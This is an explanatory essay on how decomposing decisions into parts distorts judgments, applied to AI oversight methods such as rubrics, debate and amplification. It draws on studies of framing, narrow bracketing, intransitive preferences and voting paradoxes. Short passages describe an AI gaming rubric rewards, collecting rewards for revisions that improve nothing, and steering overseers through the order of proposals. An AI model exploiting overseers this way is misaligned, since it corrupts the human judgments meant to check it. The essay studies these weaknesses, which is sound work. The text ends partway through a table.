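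### Splitting a criterion gives it more weight

Weights can shift in the same way as probabilities. In 1988, Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt had people weight the criteria in a decision, and found that a criterion received more total weight when it was divided into parts. An official who spreads 100 points over "effectiveness" and "safety" might give each 50. If the form splits "safety" into liver, heart and other side effects, the official might give effectiveness 40 and each kind of safety 20. Safety now has 60 points, although the official has learned nothing that makes it more important.

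This bias has become relevant to AI training through rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) scored medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote and assigned points to. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) used rubrics to train models. In one version, a language model checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer satisfies. In another, the grader uses the whole rubric at once and gives a single score.

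Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted items, which require an answer to be accurate, complete, clear and honest. An answer that fails only on honesty scores 75 per cent and misses a pass mark of 80. If someone replaces "complete" with three items on whether the answer covers the benefits, the risks and the alternatives, the rubric has six equally weighted items. The same dishonest answer then satisfies five of them, scores 83 per cent and passes.

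Counting every item equally has raised the weight of completeness from a quarter to a half and cut that of honesty from a quarter to a sixth, without any grader making a mistake. Even without a pass mark, a model in training would gain about 17 points instead of 25 by becoming honest, so its incentive to be honest falls by a third. The author could prevent this by giving each new item a third of the old item's weight, which would bring the score back to 75 per cent. But the experiment by Weber and colleagues suggests that people who set weights by judgment will not reduce them enough. In this example, the dishonest answer passes once the weight of honesty falls to 20 per cent.

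Splitting the honesty item would make the rubric stricter about general dishonesty but more lenient about a single lie. Suppose the rubric instead has three honesty items, for correct quotations, admitted uncertainty and disclosed conflicts of interest, and leaves the other items whole. An answer that fails all three honesty items scores only 50 per cent, while one that invents a quotation but passes everything else scores 83 per cent.

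A grader who gives one overall score does not have to count items, so the arithmetic no longer forces this result. The list may still influence the score, since a criterion that takes up half the page is likely to seem important. Weber and colleagues studied people, so separate experiments are needed to measure how strongly this affects an AI grader.

### Ten good steps and a doubtful conclusion

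Requiring a pass on every item would stop an answer from making up for dishonesty with high scores on other items. But passing each step is only weak evidence that the whole argument is sound, unless the rule also accounts for the number of steps.

Suppose an argument for approving the trial has ten steps, all of which must be correct, and the judge gives each a probability of 0.95. If the steps are independent, the probability that they are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A rule that accepts any step with a probability above 0.9 would accept the whole argument, even though it has about a 40 per cent chance of containing an error. The same rule would reject the argument if the judge considered it as one step and gave it a probability of 0.60.

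A finer split can therefore turn a rejection into an approval without improving the argument. If an argument with an overall probability of 0.60 is split into two equally strong steps, each has a probability of about 0.77 and fails, but if it is split into five, each has about 0.903 and just passes. For the whole argument to reach 0.9, each of ten independent steps has to reach about 0.99, which is similar to the level of confidence that Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask of judges.

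Independence is a strong assumption. If each of the ten steps has a 0.95 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct could be as low as 0.5, if the errors never overlap, or as high as 0.95, if they always occur together. A rule applied to each step separately cannot distinguish these cases, because each step's probability is the same in both.

Multiplying the probabilities is better than ignoring the number of steps, but it compounds small biases that all the answers share, as in the drug trial with four leaves. Support theory gives a reason to expect some such bias. A judge who considers each possible error separately may give the errors a higher total probability than a judge who is asked whether the argument contains "any error". But the judge of the whole argument may have forgotten several ways it could fail. Comparing the two answers can show that they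 disagree, but not which is closer to the truth.

### When splitting improves an answer

When researchers can check estimates against the true answer, they often find that splitting the question improves accuracy. In 1975, Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon asked people to estimate quantities that they were unlikely to know. Some estimated the quantity directly, and others estimated several components, which the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, particularly when people knew little about the quantity itself. Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic later found that people also did better when an aid gave more structure to the calculation.

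A calculation shows why this can work. Suppose the official must estimate how many people in the country would take the new heart drug, and a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10. The official could instead multiply the adult population by the share of adults who have the relevant condition and the share of those patients whom doctors would treat. If each of the three numbers is typically wrong by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3, because errors in different directions partly cancel. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 8, which is slightly better than the direct guess.

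The advantage disappears if the official could already have guessed the total to within a factor of 2. MacGregor and Armstrong tested this condition in 1994 with 280 people and ten problems. Splitting improved the estimates when the quantity was both extreme and very uncertain, but otherwise it often made them less accurate. A good split therefore replaces something people can hardly guess with parts they know reasonably well, since parts that are just as obscure only add more chances to be wrong.

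Despite their results, Redelmeier and colleagues advised doctors to split broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, because a doctor who considers one specific diagnosis against "something else" tends to be overconfident. This fits the evidence from fault trees, where the full list reminded people of causes they would otherwise have missed. But a longer list does not necessarily make estimates more accurate. In the study of the heart-attack patient, all four groups gave probabilities higher than the frequencies in the medical literature.

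For the drug trial, the case for splitting is strongest where someone could eventually check the answer. The answer to the leaf question about the trial's size comes from a multiplication, and the official can compare an estimate of liver damage with the results of later trials. The official has no similar way to check whether safety should get 50 or 60 of the 100 points, so better forecasts from one form of the question do not show that its weights are better too.

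## What is lost when each part is judged alone

Even if every leaf question had a stable answer, a decomposition could still go wrong, because people who judge the parts one at a time may accept a combination they would reject as a whole. Economists use the term narrow bracketing for making choices separately without working out their combined effect.

### Two reasonable choices and a bad total

In the article that introduced the disease problem, Tversky and Kahneman also asked 150 students to make a pair of decisions, telling them to examine both before answering. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, and 84 per cent took the sure gain. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000, and 87 per cent took the gamble.

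Each of these choices is easy to defend alone, but together they make a bad combination. The sure $240 is only $10 less than the gamble pays on average, and many sensible people would give up $10 to avoid a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing. In the second decision, both options lose $750 on average, but the gamble offers a chance of losing nothing.

| Pair of choices | Result with 25% probability | Result with 75% probability | Share who chose it |
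|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain and risky loss | +$240 | −$760 | 73% |
| Risky gain and sure loss | +$250 | −$750 | 3% |

The unpopular pair is $10 better in both the good case and the bad one, so no attitude to risk can justify the popular pair. Decision theorists say the better pair dominates the other. When Tversky and Kahneman showed the combined results to another 86 people, all chose the better pair. In a version with amounts a fiftieth of the size, where one participant in ten played for real money, 60 per cent still chose the dominated pair and 6 per cent the better one.

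Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, repeated the experiment in London with 190 people, mostly students. When the gains and losses were real and no larger than £10, 28 per cent chose the dominated pair. With imaginary stakes, the share was 34 per cent for the same amounts and 54 per cent for amounts a hundred times larger. It was 66 per cent in a survey of American households that used the original dollar amounts. Showing people the combined results cut the share to zero in the laboratory and 6 per cent in the survey.

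Showing people the two decisions together made little difference. In one of the survey's other examples, 53 per cent chose the dominated pair when both decisions were on one screen, compared with 44 per cent when they were on separate screens with other tasks in between. In another, the share was slightly higher with separate screens. People with more education or better mathematical skills did not do significantly better. From the survey as a whole, Rabin and Weizsäcker estimated that people bracketed narrowly in about 89 per cent of cases.

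The habit may be weaker outside gambling. Ellis and Freeman (2024), in *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, classified people by how they invested money, divided it between others and shopped for goods with assigned values. Only 3 per cent considered their investment decisions together. When shopping, 28 per cent did so, and some seemed to learn to do it, but 67 per cent still considered each decision separately. Wong and Feldman (2025), in *Choice Bracketing revisited*, repeated seven studies of bracketing and related effects with 896 Americans and found support for six, including the study of paired decisions. The exception was a study of whether people are more willing to take a bet when they decide on five days' bets at once.

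### Why almost anyone can fall into the trap

Rabin and Weizsäcker also proved a much more general result, of which the paired decisions are one instance. Their theorem uses the risk premium, which is a gamble's average payoff minus the guaranteed sum that a person considers equally good. If someone values a 50 per cent chance of gaining $1,000 at $450, the premium is $50, because the gamble pays $500 on average. The premium is negative for someone who values a gamble at more than its average payoff.

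Raising or lowering every outcome of a gamble by the same sum can change the premium. By the theorem, if the premium changes by more than some amount δ, there is a pair of independent choices, each with two options, in which a narrow bracketer will pick a combination that is worse by δ than another available combination.

The proof constructs the pair. Suppose the person above regards a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000 as no worse than a sure loss of $480, a premium of −$20. This is the first gamble with $1,000 subtracted from each outcome. Now offer the person two choices:

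1. A sure gain of $451, or a 50 per cent chance of gaining $1,000.
2. A sure loss of $481, or a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

The person takes the sure gain in the first choice and the gamble in the second, and ends up with either +$451 or −$549. The opposite choices would have led to +$519 or −$481, which is the same gamble with an extra $68. The person paid $49 to avoid a risk in the first choice and $19 to keep an identical risk in the second. The argument applies to anyone who puts different prices on the same risk in different places, whatever the figures and whether or not one choice is about gains and the other about losses.

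People lose nothing by deciding each part separately only if their risk premium stays the same when every outcome shifts by the same sum. For them, what happens in one part doesn't affect the best choice in another. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and it includes complete indifference to risk. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that economists widely agree that such preferences are not the best description of people. They also show that, for anyone else, giving even a tiny weight to the parts considered separately makes a dominated choice possible. With the preferences they estimated from the survey, a typical person could lose about $183 in a single pair of choices with outcomes between −$1,550 and $2,500.

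The theorem doesn't show how often such pairs arise in practice. They are still a concern for a tree with thousands of leaves, because a long series of varied decisions has many chances to include a bad pair, and one is enough to make the whole series worse than it had to be.

### Judging one option at a time

A decomposition can also separate the options, for example by asking one official to score the high-dose trial and another to score the low-dose trial. In experiments by the psychologist Christopher Hsee, separating the options was enough to reverse people's preferences.

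Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would pay a computer programmer who had to use a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had an average grade of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $26,800 if they saw the experienced one and $32,700 if they saw the one with better grades. The difference between the two offers when students saw both candidates could be due to chance, but the change between conditions is far too large for that.

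Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. The students knew what a grade of 4.9 meant at their own university, but had little idea whether 10 programs in KY was a lot, so they relied on the grade when they saw only one candidate. When they saw both, they could tell that 70 programs was much better than 10, and experience began to count. An attribute can therefore lose most of its influence when the judge has nothing to compare it with, even if the judge considers it important.

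Extra information can help, but the judgment then depends on which information the judge receives. Hsee and colleagues imagine two applicants who score 610 and 590 on an admissions test, each seen by a different assessor. Assessors who know nothing about the test should rate the two about equally. If they learn that the average score is 600, one applicant looks good and the other bad, but if the average is 500, both look good. Similarly, an official who reads that 2 in 100 volunteers will suffer liver damage would find the risk easier to judge with figures from comparable trials, but the choice of trials could determine the answer.

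People who judge an option on its own can value it less after something useful is added to it. Hsee (1998), in *Less Is Better*, offered students a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware, or a set of 40 that contained the same 24, 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. Students who saw only one set would pay an average of $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger. Those who saw both would pay an average of $29.70 for the smaller and $32.03 for the larger. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated the 1998 experiments. Their conference summary, *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), reports that the preference for the smaller set remained large (d = 0.76, against 0.97 originally), but the evidence for the opposite preference when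 people compared the sets side by side was weaker.

An AI system's report could lose marks in the same way. If it contains 24 sound findings, adding 7 more sound ones and 9 weak ones, clearly labeled as weak, gives the reader more useful information. But the longer version may score lower when each version is judged alone, and training on those scores would teach the system to leave findings out.

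Side-by-side comparison is not always better, however. Hsee points out that it reveals objective quality better, but that people usually experience one option at a time, so separate judgments may better predict their satisfaction. Sometimes it is unclear which answer to trust. In a study that Hsee and colleagues describe, people considered ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements directly, 75 per cent preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each, but when they saw the settlements one at a time, 71 per cent rated the equal split as more acceptable. Direct comparison draws attention to the extra $100 and separate rating to fairness, which is a legitimate concern.

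### Sincere answers and an unacceptable plan

Suppose a regulator must decide two parts of a plan to replace an old heart drug with a new one, and an AI system sends each part to a different official. The first official chooses between a dosing scheme that would certainly prevent 24 heart attacks and one that has a 25 per cent chance of preventing 100 and otherwise prevents none. The second chooses between switching patients gradually, which would certainly cause 75 heart attacks, and switching them all at once, which has a 75 per cent chance of causing 100 and otherwise causes none. The numbers are Tversky and Kahneman's, scaled down and applied to heart attacks.

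If the officials respond as most people did to the disease problem, they will choose the certain benefit and the risky switch. Together, these choices lead to either 24 fewer heart attacks or 76 more. The opposite choices would have led to 25 fewer or 75 more, with the same probabilities. The officials' plan therefore results in one more heart attack in either case, and either official would probably reject it after seeing the two totals side by side. Yet both answered sincerely, and neither was unreasonable about the question they were asked.

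This may be the most serious difficulty for decomposition, because the usual warning signs are missing. A developer can discover a framing effect by trying two wordings, but here each leaf could get the same answer under every wording, and more judges would only confirm it. Unlike some contradictions in group decisions, the problem doesn't require disagreement between people, since one official answering both questions would be likely to make the same mistake.

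The formal guarantees of stability and robustness do not help either, because they limit what happens when leaf answers change, and in this case the answers don't change. If the agreed procedure is to take the preferred option in each part, the resulting plan is correct by definition. A debater can defend it honestly and win, because the judge really does prefer the chosen option at whichever leaf the opponent challenges. The opponent has a decisive argument against the plan, but it concerns the total, so the opponent cannot make it under a protocol that allows challenges only to individual steps.

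### Asking about the whole

A decomposition can often catch conflicts between parts by including questions about how they interact. For example, one official might accept a high dose, assuming that volunteers will have weekly blood tests, while another accepts monthly tests, assuming that the dose will be low. Asking "Are monthly tests enough at this dose?" would expose the mismatch.

Asking "Do these two parts interact?" works for the dose and the tests because the dose affects how often volunteers need tests. In the paired decisions, neither gamble affects the other, so the correct answer is no. The problem comes from adding up the outcomes, and to reveal it, someone has to know to ask "Which of these combined results do you prefer?"

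The number of pairs to check grows quickly with the number of parts. A plan with 4 parts has 6 pairs, one with 20 has 190, and one with 100 has 4,950. Checking every pair may still not be enough. Suppose three tests in a trial each take 200 millilitres of blood from a volunteer, and the safe limit is 500. Any two tests stay within the limit, but all three together exceed it. With 20 parts and two options for each, there are more than a million complete plans to compare. The questions also get longer as they cover more parts, until the judge has to consider the whole plan at once, which decomposition was supposed to make unnecessary.

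Debate could reduce this burden, since an opponent who has found a bad combination of answers can point it out, and the judge doesn't have to check the others. The rules would have to let the opponent propose a different combination as well as dispute single leaves. In amplification, whoever writes the final answer sees all the subanswers, but a list of preferred options doesn't show their combined effect. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people would need computational aids to combine practical decisions such as investments. Where the outcomes share a unit, such as dollars or heart attacks, software could add them and show the judge the totals. But it can't combine liver damage with the clarity of a consent form without a value judgment about how much each matters.

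People can still choose badly when the options are added up correctly. In one of Rabin and Weizsäcker's examples, the combined options were an even chance of losing $1,000 or getting nothing, and an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $100. The second is plainly better, yet 29 per cent of people chose the first. Rabin and Weizsäcker had no good explanation, but tentatively suggested that the first option may have appealed because it contained fewer amounts, or because the small gain in the second made the loss look larger.

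Another solution suggested by the theorem is to ask judges at the leaves only for estimates of the outcomes and their probabilities, not for preferences. A fixed formula with a constant attitude to risk could then choose between the options. It would never choose a dominated combination of independent gambles. But somebody has to decide how cautious the formula should be, and its choices will sometimes differ from the judges' own. A risk-neutral formula, for example, would reject the sure $240 that 84 per cent of the students preferred.

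## How combining small verdicts can produce cycles and contradictions

A protocol can rank many options by asking a judge to compare two at a time, but this only works if the judge's choices are transitive. The official in the earlier example preferred the low dose to the medium, the medium to the high, and the high to the low, so no ranking fits all three choices. When several judges share the work, their combined verdicts can contradict each other even if every judge is consistent.

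### Small differences and large ones

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. He used five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00, and each one after it raised the chance by 1/24 and cut the prize by 25 cents, so the last offered an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. The gambles with better chances were worth more on average, but the cards showed the chance only as a black slice of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing the two extremes.

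Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky kept the eight whose answers already leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each compared every pair of gambles 20 times. Six students' majority choices contained a cycle, and by Tversky's test the result was statistically significant for five. One student chose the bigger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time. Because of the screening, the experiment shows that reliable cycles are possible but not how common they are.

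A sensible rule can produce this pattern. The official might consider differences in benefit of 10 points or less too uncertain to matter and pick the safer dose in those cases. If the low, medium and high doses score 60, 70 and 80 for benefit, this rule produces the official's circular preferences, because only the 20-point gap between low and high counts. In a second experiment, Tversky found cycles of this kind when students chose between college applicants. None realised their choices were intransitive, and a few emphatically denied that they could be. One student called the rule "a reasonable way to make choices" when Tversky explained it to him.

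The official doesn't have to ignore small differences to end up in a cycle. Tversky also analysed a judge who compares two options on one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds these up. Such a judge prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + … > 0,

where uᵢ measures how good an option is on attribute i, and φᵢ measures how much a difference of a given size counts. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, the judge's choices are always transitive only if every difference counts in exact proportion to its size. An official who finds a large gap in safety more than twice as alarming as a gap half that size will therefore have circular preferences over some set of options.

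Tversky thought people were more likely to compare options this way when they see the attributes one after another, and more likely to evaluate each option as a whole when they see the options one after another. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) supports this with three experiments, in which people's choices were transitive much more often when the display made it easier to combine each option's attributes. Splitting a question into "Which trial is safer?" and "Which trial is more useful?" could therefore make cycles more likely. Scoring each trial as a whole rules out cycles, because ranking by score is always transitive, but Hsee's experiments showed that people who score options separately can neglect whatever is hard to judge without a comparison.

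### Cycles or changing preferences

Cycles are difficult to identify because people don't always make the same choice twice. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that most of the evidence fits people whose preferences vary but are transitive at every moment. Suppose the official's ranking of the doses depends on which report they read last. From best to worst, the ranking is low, medium, high a third of the time; medium, high, low another third; and high, low, medium the rest. The official's preferences are never circular at any one moment, but over many comparisons the official will choose low over medium two-thirds of the time, and will choose medium over high and high over low just as often.

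Regenwetter and colleagues therefore used a different test. If P(x, y) is the probability of choosing x over y, any mixture of transitive rankings must satisfy

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

For the official, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which just passes. For the student who took the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15 per cent of the time, one of the sums is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15. This exceeds the limit, but with 20 choices per pair the excess could be due to chance. Only one of Tversky's eight students exceeded the limits by a statistically significant amount. Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two new sets of gambles, and again only one student significantly violated the condition. *Risky decision making* also lists several studies that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern.

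However, passing this test is weak evidence of transitive preferences. An official's preferences could run in one circle on half of all days and in the opposite circle on the rest. Each dose would then win half of its comparisons, so every sum would be 0.5 and the official would pass easily without ever having had a transitive preference. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts the approach of Regenwetter and colleagues, in which a person draws a ranking at random for each choice, with a rival method that estimates people's error rates.

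More recently, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues found stronger evidence of cycles. Their paper, *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), compared how well transitive and intransitive models explained Tversky's data and four replications, with 116 people in total. They found strong support for an intransitive model in 35 per cent of the 116, a total that includes 26 people who were screened out early and left no data to analyse. For 23 per cent, the favoured model also broke the limit that applies to mixtures of transitive rankings. One of these was the student with the sum of 1.15, whose choices Regenwetter and colleagues had considered compatible with transitive preferences. Both conclusions can be correct, because data that are too sparse to rule out one explanation may still fit another much better.

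Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate cycles from noise. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so mistaken choices tend to be slow. If someone had chosen x more often than y at every point in time, the researchers inferred that the person really preferred x. In two experiments with 90 people in total, they could establish every preference in 21 and 54 per cent of the possible loops of options. On average, 19 per cent of those loops in one experiment and 14 per cent in the other were cycles that noise could not explain. Typically, people accepted a series of small cuts in the prize for small improvements in the odds, and then undid them all with one large trade. The conclusion depends on the link between speed and strength of preference. Ranyard and colleagues also analysed one of the two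 datasets, so the two studies are not fully independent.

How often cycles occur depends heavily on the options. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared motives in pairs, and on average only 4 per cent of their sets of three motives violated transitivity. About 60 per cent of the students had no violations. Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed the lotteries in *Predictably intransitive preferences* to produce cycles, and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern. Humphrey argues that some of the cycles in other experiments came from how the researchers split events into parts.

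The low rate for ordinary questions is reassuring if nobody has chosen the options with the judge's habits in mind. Tversky similarly argued that mental shortcuts work well as long as "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". In debate and amplification, an AI system may supply the options.

### Power over the order of comparisons

When a judge's preferences are circular, whoever arranges the comparisons can decide the winner. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and a protocol picks one option through a two-round knockout.

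| First comparison | Winner | Second comparison | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | B | A against B | A |
| C against A | C | B against C | B |
| A against B | A | C against A | C |

When a judge's preferences among three options form a cycle, the option that sits out the first round of a knockout always wins. The judge answers every question sincerely and never sees a contradiction, because the knockout leaves out the comparison that would reveal it. A knockout between eight options uses only 7 of the 28 possible comparisons, so it could easily miss a cycle. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) recommends calculating the share of intransitive triplets before relying on a ranking built from pairs. This can expose a cycle, but choosing a winner from a cycle requires another rule.

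A series of small revisions can have the same effect as a knockout. Tversky describes a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He agrees to power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, each time because the extra cost seems small next to the price of the car. He ends up with a $2,593 car and realises he would rather have the simple one. An official who approves amendments to a drug trial one at a time could end up with a trial they like less than the original. Asking the official to compare the final version with the first would catch this, but comparing each version only with the previous one would not.

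Developers who train a reward model on comparisons can influence how it ranks outputs by choosing how often to compare each pair. The standard method gives each output a score and assumes that the probability of preferring one output to another depends on the difference between their scores. These scores cannot represent a cycle. If judges always choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and developers collect equally many comparisons of each pair, all three outputs get the same score. If they collect 100 comparisons of A with B, 100 of B with C and only 10 of C with A, the best-fitting scores put A first and C last, because only 10 comparisons contradict that order. If A and B were the pair compared only 10 times, B would come first.

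The traditional argument that circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. Suppose the official has the low-dose trial but would pay $1,000 from the budget to switch to the high dose, $1,000 more to switch from high to medium, and $1,000 more to switch from medium back to low. After three trades, the official has the original trial and $3,000 less. Someone who kept offering these trades could empty the budget.

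Real people are harder to exploit than this. They might see where the trades are leading and refuse the first one, or notice after one round that they have paid for nothing. Tversky cites evidence that people who learn that their choices are intransitive tend to change them. He also notes that people usually commit to a choice and don't compare it with options already rejected, so they rarely complete the cycle. The pump also works less reliably if the official's preferences vary between transitive rankings. An official who accepts each trade independently with a probability of 2/3 will complete a round only about 30 per cent of the time.

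The money pump therefore explains what is wrong with circular preferences better than it predicts what people will do. But some of the protections disappear when a model trained on the official's past choices replaces the official. If the model has learned the cycle, it will reproduce the cycle every time the questions are asked. An AI system that earns a reward for each revision the model prefers could then keep collecting rewards without improving the trial.

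### Panels with circular majorities

A panel can have circular preferences even when none of its members do. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this in 1785. Suppose Ana ranks the doses low, medium, high; Ben ranks them medium, high, low; and Chloe ranks them high, low, medium. Low beats medium, medium beats high, and high beats low, each by two votes to one. These are the same three rankings as in the example of the official who kept changing their mind, but here each is held by a different person.

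If each of the six possible rankings were equally likely for each person, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce a cycle. Real panels may produce fewer cycles, because people who have the same evidence often agree. Recruiting judges who are more consistent won't prevent these cycles, because every judge is already consistent. The table of knockouts also applies to a panel with a cycle, so the order of the votes decides the winner.

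In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that the order of votes can matter far more than this when options vary along two or more dimensions. In his model, each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Unless some option beats or ties every other, a series of majority votes can lead from any option to any other.

Suppose the panel has to set the dose and the length of the trial. Ana's ideal is 100 mg for 100 days, Ben's is 140 mg for 100 days, and Chloe's is 100 mg for 140 days. They treat a milligram as equal to a day, and each prefers plans that are closer to their own ideal in straight-line distance. The current plan is 110 mg for 110 days. Someone then proposes four changes, one after another.

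| Plan | Distance from Ana's ideal | Distance from Ben's ideal | Distance from Chloe's ideal | In favour of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 mg, 110 days | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | |
| 129 mg, 129 days | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Ben and Chloe |
| 129 mg, 72 days | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 | Ana and Ben |
| 167 mg, 110 days | 67.7 | 28.8 | 73.4 | Ben and Chloe |
| 34 mg, 110 days | 66.8 | 106.5 | 72.5 | Ana and Chloe |

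Every change wins by two votes to one, but all three officials think the last plan is much worse than the first. Each change is a tiny improvement for the two officials who vote for it but can be a large loss for the third, and different officials are outvoted on different changes.

McKelvey's theorem relies on the strong assumptions that voters answer each question sincerely without looking ahead, and that whoever sets the agenda knows their preferences, can propose anything and decides when to stop. If the panel set only the dose, there would be no cycle, because the middle official's preferred dose would beat every alternative. Legislatures are also more stable than the theorem might suggest, partly because members anticipate later votes and rules restrict who can propose amendments.

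Some of these protections are weaker in oversight. Judges who answer isolated leaf questions cannot look ahead, and most plans vary along many dimensions. An AI system that writes the proposals and can predict the votes would have much of the power McKelvey gives the agenda setter. A final vote between the last plan and the original would block the last plan in this example, but not plans that only a minority considers worse than the original.

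### Majorities that contradict themselves

When a question is split into parts, judges more often decide whether claims are true or acceptable than which option they prefer. Majority verdicts on these claims can also contradict each other. Suppose the panel should approve the drug trial only if the earlier studies are convincing (P) and the risk to the liver is acceptable (Q).

| | P: the studies are convincing | Q: the liver risk is acceptable | P and Q: approve the trial |
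|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but most accept the first premise, most accept the second, and most reject the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this pattern in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma.

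A protocol that takes a majority vote on each leaf and then applies a fixed rule would approve this trial. Its output is consistent because nobody votes on the conclusion, but two of the three officials would reject the trial. With more leaves, the protocol can approve a trial that every official would reject. If four officials consider the four original leaf questions and each rejects a different one, every leaf passes by three votes to one. If ten officials each reject a different leaf out of ten, every leaf passes with 90 per cent support.

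A higher threshold would help, but it has to rise with the number of leaves. The threshold must be above 1 − 1/(2k) of the votes to guarantee that a majority of the panel would accept all k leaves. This is 87.5 per cent for 4 leaves, 95 per cent for 10 and about 99.5 per cent for 99. If each leaf goes to different people, as with the four strangers in the earlier version of this example, the protocol cannot show whether anyone would accept all the leaves.

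It isn't obvious that the protocol should follow the majority's view of the whole trial. Suppose both questions have right answers, and each of three officials is right about each premise with probability 0.7, independently. If both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to approval 61 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for voting on the conclusion, because an official votes yes on the conclusion only after getting both premises right. But if the studies are convincing and the liver risk is unacceptable, voting on the premises wrongly approves the trial 17 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for voting on the conclusion. Splitting the question therefore makes the panel more likely to approve both good and bad trials, and whether that is an improvement depends on which mistake matters more. If the acceptability of the liver risk has no answer apart from what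 people say, this calculation cannot show which method is better.

The dilemma also affects the formal guarantees, because Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the parts give the correct answer to the whole. This panel violates that requirement if majority opinion defines the correct answer to every question, including whether to approve the trial. The requirement holds if majority opinion defines only the answers to the leaves, but then the guarantee does not reflect what most of the panel thinks about the trial itself.

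### Why a better voting rule is not enough

In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the problem is not specific to majority voting. They considered groups of two or more people who judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the negations of these claims. No procedure for combining their judgments can meet all of the following conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for any combination of views, as long as each person's own views are complete and logically consistent and include whatever follows from them.
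- **Anonymity:** everyone's judgments count equally, so swapping two people's views makes no difference.
- **Systematicity:** the group's verdict on a claim depends only on what people think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim.
- **Collective rationality:** the group's views are also complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

In the proof for three people, anonymity and systematicity together mean that the group's verdict on any claim depends only on how many people accept it. In the table above, two people accept P and one accepts its negation. The group has to accept exactly one of these, so either two votes are enough to accept a claim and one is not, or one vote is enough and two are not. Both rules lead to a contradiction. Under the first, the group accepts P and accepts Q but rejects "P and Q". Under the second, it accepts "P and Q" but rejects P.

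Other odd-sized groups can produce the same contradiction. In a panel of 101, for example, 51 people could accept P, 51 could accept Q, and only 50 could accept both. Even-sized groups can have a simpler problem. If exactly half the members accept P, P and its negation get equally many votes, so the group must accept both or neither.

A protocol that combines leaf verdicts by a fixed rule avoids the contradiction by giving up systematicity. The panel votes on P and Q, and the protocol derives the verdict on "P and Q" from those votes instead of from the members' own judgments of "P and Q". This is a reasonable choice, but it gives power to whoever decides which claims are the leaves. Ana, Ben and Chloe approve the trial if the leaves are P and Q, but reject it if they vote only on whether to approve it.

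Giving up one of the other conditions also has drawbacks. The panel could violate anonymity by letting a single expert decide everything, but the verdict would then depend on that person's mistakes and susceptibility to framing. It could sometimes return no verdict, but somebody would still have to decide what to do about the trial. The developers could also hope that the judges' views happen to combine consistently. List showed that majority voting is consistent if the judges can stand in a line so that, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. A panel of people with similar reasons for disagreeing might come close to this, but the developers would have to collect each judge's views on every leaf to check.

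### When early answers settle later ones

Some protocols settle questions one at a time and don't reopen them. In 2004, List analysed a procedure of this kind, in which a group votes on each claim in turn unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, which it then accepts without a vote. This keeps the group's decisions consistent, but the outcome can depend on the order of the claims. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, the six possible orders lead to three different outcomes.

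| Order of the claims | Settled by vote | Settled by implication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
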